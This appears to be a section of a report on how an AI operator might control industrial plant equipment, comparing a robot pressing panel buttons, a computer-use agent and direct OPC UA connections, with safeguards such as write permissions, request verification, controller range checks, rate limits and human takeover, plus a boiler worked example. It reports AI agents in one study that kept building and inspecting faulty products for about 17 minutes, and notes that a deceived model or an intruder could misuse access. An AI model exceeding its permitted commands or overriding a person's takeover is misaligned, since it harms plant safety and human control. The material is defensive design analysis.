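*The AccessOPCUA OPC UA server in the process gateway allows write requests* (2022), a note by COPA-DATA about its own software, reports that when a variable's status was invalid, the server still accepted a new value but did not send it to the controller. Reading the variable then returned the new value, so an AI that checked its command this way would have wrongly concluded that the command had worked. The AI should check the variable's status and read a different variable that responds to the action, such as a heater's current.

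#### Explicit modes

A controller can publish its mode as a word, so the AI doesn't have to interpret a switch position. But engineers have to include the mode among the published variables, and they may not be able to if the selector switch is wired straight into a motor's circuit, because the controller may not receive the switch's signal.

#### A check and an action in one step

A controller can check a condition at the moment it acts, so there is almost no chance of it acting on an outdated reading. A data connection alone does not give an AI this protection. If the AI reads the pressure, reasons for five seconds and then writes "open", its reading is as old as if it had spent those five seconds reasoning after looking at a screen.

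Sending several commands together can also go wrong if only some of them succeed. Under FieldComm Group's *Field Device Integration (FDI)* (2019), a standard for connecting field devices, a server that fails to write one value in a group still writes the others. If an AI sent "feed pump on" and "burner on" together through such a server, the burner command could go through even though the pump command had failed.

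#### Limits on each command

The OPC Foundation's *AccessLevelType* defines separate read and write permissions for each OPC UA variable. Engineers can therefore let the AI read everything but change only one setting.

In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to control a simulated factory. Their software removed commands from the AI's list when the state of the factory made them impossible, such as inspecting a product that was not yet in the inspection station. Three arrangements of AI agents completed 87 to 93 percent of the runs.

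The filter could not help when a permitted command reported success but did nothing. When part of a conveyor failed this way, one arrangement found another route in all ten runs, but the other two did so in only four and five runs. In another test, where one station held only defective parts, the arrangement that had handled the conveyor best failed in eight of ten runs. In those eight runs, it kept building and inspecting faulty products for about 17 minutes on average.

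#### Requests in place of commands

*Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) describes a compromise from NAMUR, an association for automation in the process industries. Outside software receives read-only data and can send requests, but not commands, to the plant. Separate software checks who sent the request, whether that sender may make it, and whether the plant is ready. It rejects any request it cannot carry out in full.

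In one example, the outside software can send only commands to open or close a water tank's inlet valve. The checking software blocks a close command if the water is below the midpoint between its minimum and maximum levels. This would suit an AI operator well, because even a confused or deceived model could use only the permitted commands. A short gap remains between reading the water level and sending the command.

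### Testing the case for the human panel

#### People can see the AI and take over

Someone watching a robot can easily see its hand on a switch, but in an unstaffed boiler room, a log of every command is more useful. A computer-use agent's clicks are also visible only to someone looking at the same screen.

A person who knows the panel can take over without learning anything new, but a robot standing in front of it may be in the way. A direct connection keeps the panel free, but the AI could undo the person's change a second later unless the switch between "person" and "AI" also blocks commands from the connection.

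#### No new path into the plant's network

CISA and its partner agencies recommend sending the AI data from the plant's network without giving it lasting access to that network. A robot that presses buttons doesn't need that access. But most robots have their own network connection, and an intruder who takes control of one can press any button it can reach. A computer-use agent that logs in to plant software from outside is also a path into the network.

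#### Existing limits still apply

Some limits exist only in the panel. If the panel's keys can't enter a pressure above 8 bar but the controller accepts any number, a command sent directly to the controller can set a higher pressure. Instrumentation Tools' *#8 PLC Best Practices* therefore recommends that the controller check again that the value is within the permitted range.

Dale Peterson's *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021) argues that this check would have prevented the attack reported that year at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida. The intruder reportedly used the plant's operator screen to raise a chemical dose, so a panel does not guarantee sensible limits either. Before connecting an AI, engineers should send out-of-range values to the controller while the machine is safely isolated and confirm that it rejects them.

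#### The AI can act only so fast

A robot that presses a key once a second needs 40 seconds to raise a setting by 40 steps, which gives a person time to intervene. The delay does not help when one press is enough to do damage, or when a computer-use agent can type the final value at once. The controller can limit how fast a setting changes, whichever route the command takes, which is more dependable than relying on a slow robot.

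### Would better buttons help robots too?

In September 2026, Goedicke and colleagues argued that automation makes physical controls more important, because touchscreens and menus hide what the machine is doing and make it harder to intervene. They want people and automated systems to share the same buttons and switches. The controls could move, resist or rise to suggest the next action. In a chemical plant, for example, a cover could open over the emergency stop when conditions became unstable.

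They point out that the car safety organisation Euro NCAP now requires physical controls for some functions before giving a car its top rating. They also admire music synthesizers on which each control has one function. They have not yet shown that their own controls help people, and they did not test robots.

Some of these features should also help a robot. A button with only one function cannot be in the wrong mode, and ApBot located buttons with a clear physical edge more easily than flat ones. A switch that moves by itself would still need a written label for a robot to read.

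Other features could make a robot's job harder. A robot that relies on stored button positions will touch a button 3 mm early if the button has risen by 3 mm. A robot might also take an uncovered emergency stop as an order, where a person would see it as a suggestion. A computer-use agent gains nothing from physical buttons and couldn't operate a panel that had them instead of a screen. An owner who wants a person to make a particular decision might choose physical buttons for that reason.

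### A boiler with a local panel

Suppose a robot has to raise a steam boiler's target pressure from 6 to 7 bar. The local panel has a pressure gauge, a mode display, and "up" and "down" keys that change the target by 0.1 bar. A glass tube on the boiler shows the water level. A safety valve and a low-water cut-off provide independent protection. The comparison below is an inference from evidence on other equipment.

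A robot using only the panel must read the pressure, water level and mode, then press "up" ten times. If it gets each reading right 93 percent of the time and each press right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, it completes the job without a mistake about 73 percent of the time (0.93³ × 0.99¹⁰).

With a read-only feed, the robot gets the pressure, level, mode and target as data but still presses the keys. It can check the target after each press and stop when it reaches 7.0, so a missed or doubled press does little harm. It can also compare the level in the feed with the level in the glass tube. If the feed shows 60 percent and the robot sees no water line in the tube, it should stop and call a person, because a completely full tube can look the same as an empty one.

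With a full direct connection, the AI writes "7.0". It cannot press the wrong key, but it could write "70" or change the wrong variable.

| Source of error | Panel alone | Read-only feed, actions through the panel | Full direct connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread value or unit | Remains | Mostly gone if the feed includes units | Mostly gone if the data include units |
| Unknown mode | Depends on the display | Gone if the controller publishes the mode | Gone if the controller publishes the mode |
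| Wrong key or number of presses | Remains | Remains, but the feed quickly shows a wrong target | Replaced by a wrong value or variable |
| Change just before the action | Remains | Smaller, because the robot can check the feed until it presses | Almost gone if the controller checks the conditions |
| Stuck level sensor | Robot can read the glass tube | Robot can compare the tube with the feed | Unnoticed without a second measurement |
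| Commands from an intruder | Possible through the robot | Possible through the robot | Possible through the connection |

If the target changes only a few times a day, using the read-only feed for readings and the panel for actions looks like the best choice. It removes most reading errors and keeps the glass tube as a second source of evidence, without letting outside software write to the controller. The robot could still hit a neighbouring key that does something serious, such as starting the burner, so that key needs a guard.

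A full direct connection becomes more attractive when adjustments are frequent or must be quick, provided the AI can write only the target pressure and the controller enforces the allowed range. The owner should then ask whether the AI needs to operate the boiler at all. Köhle and colleagues suggest that a model could instead write the control program, which engineers would approve after a test in simulation. If the pressure only has to rise at six every morning, a timer can raise it.
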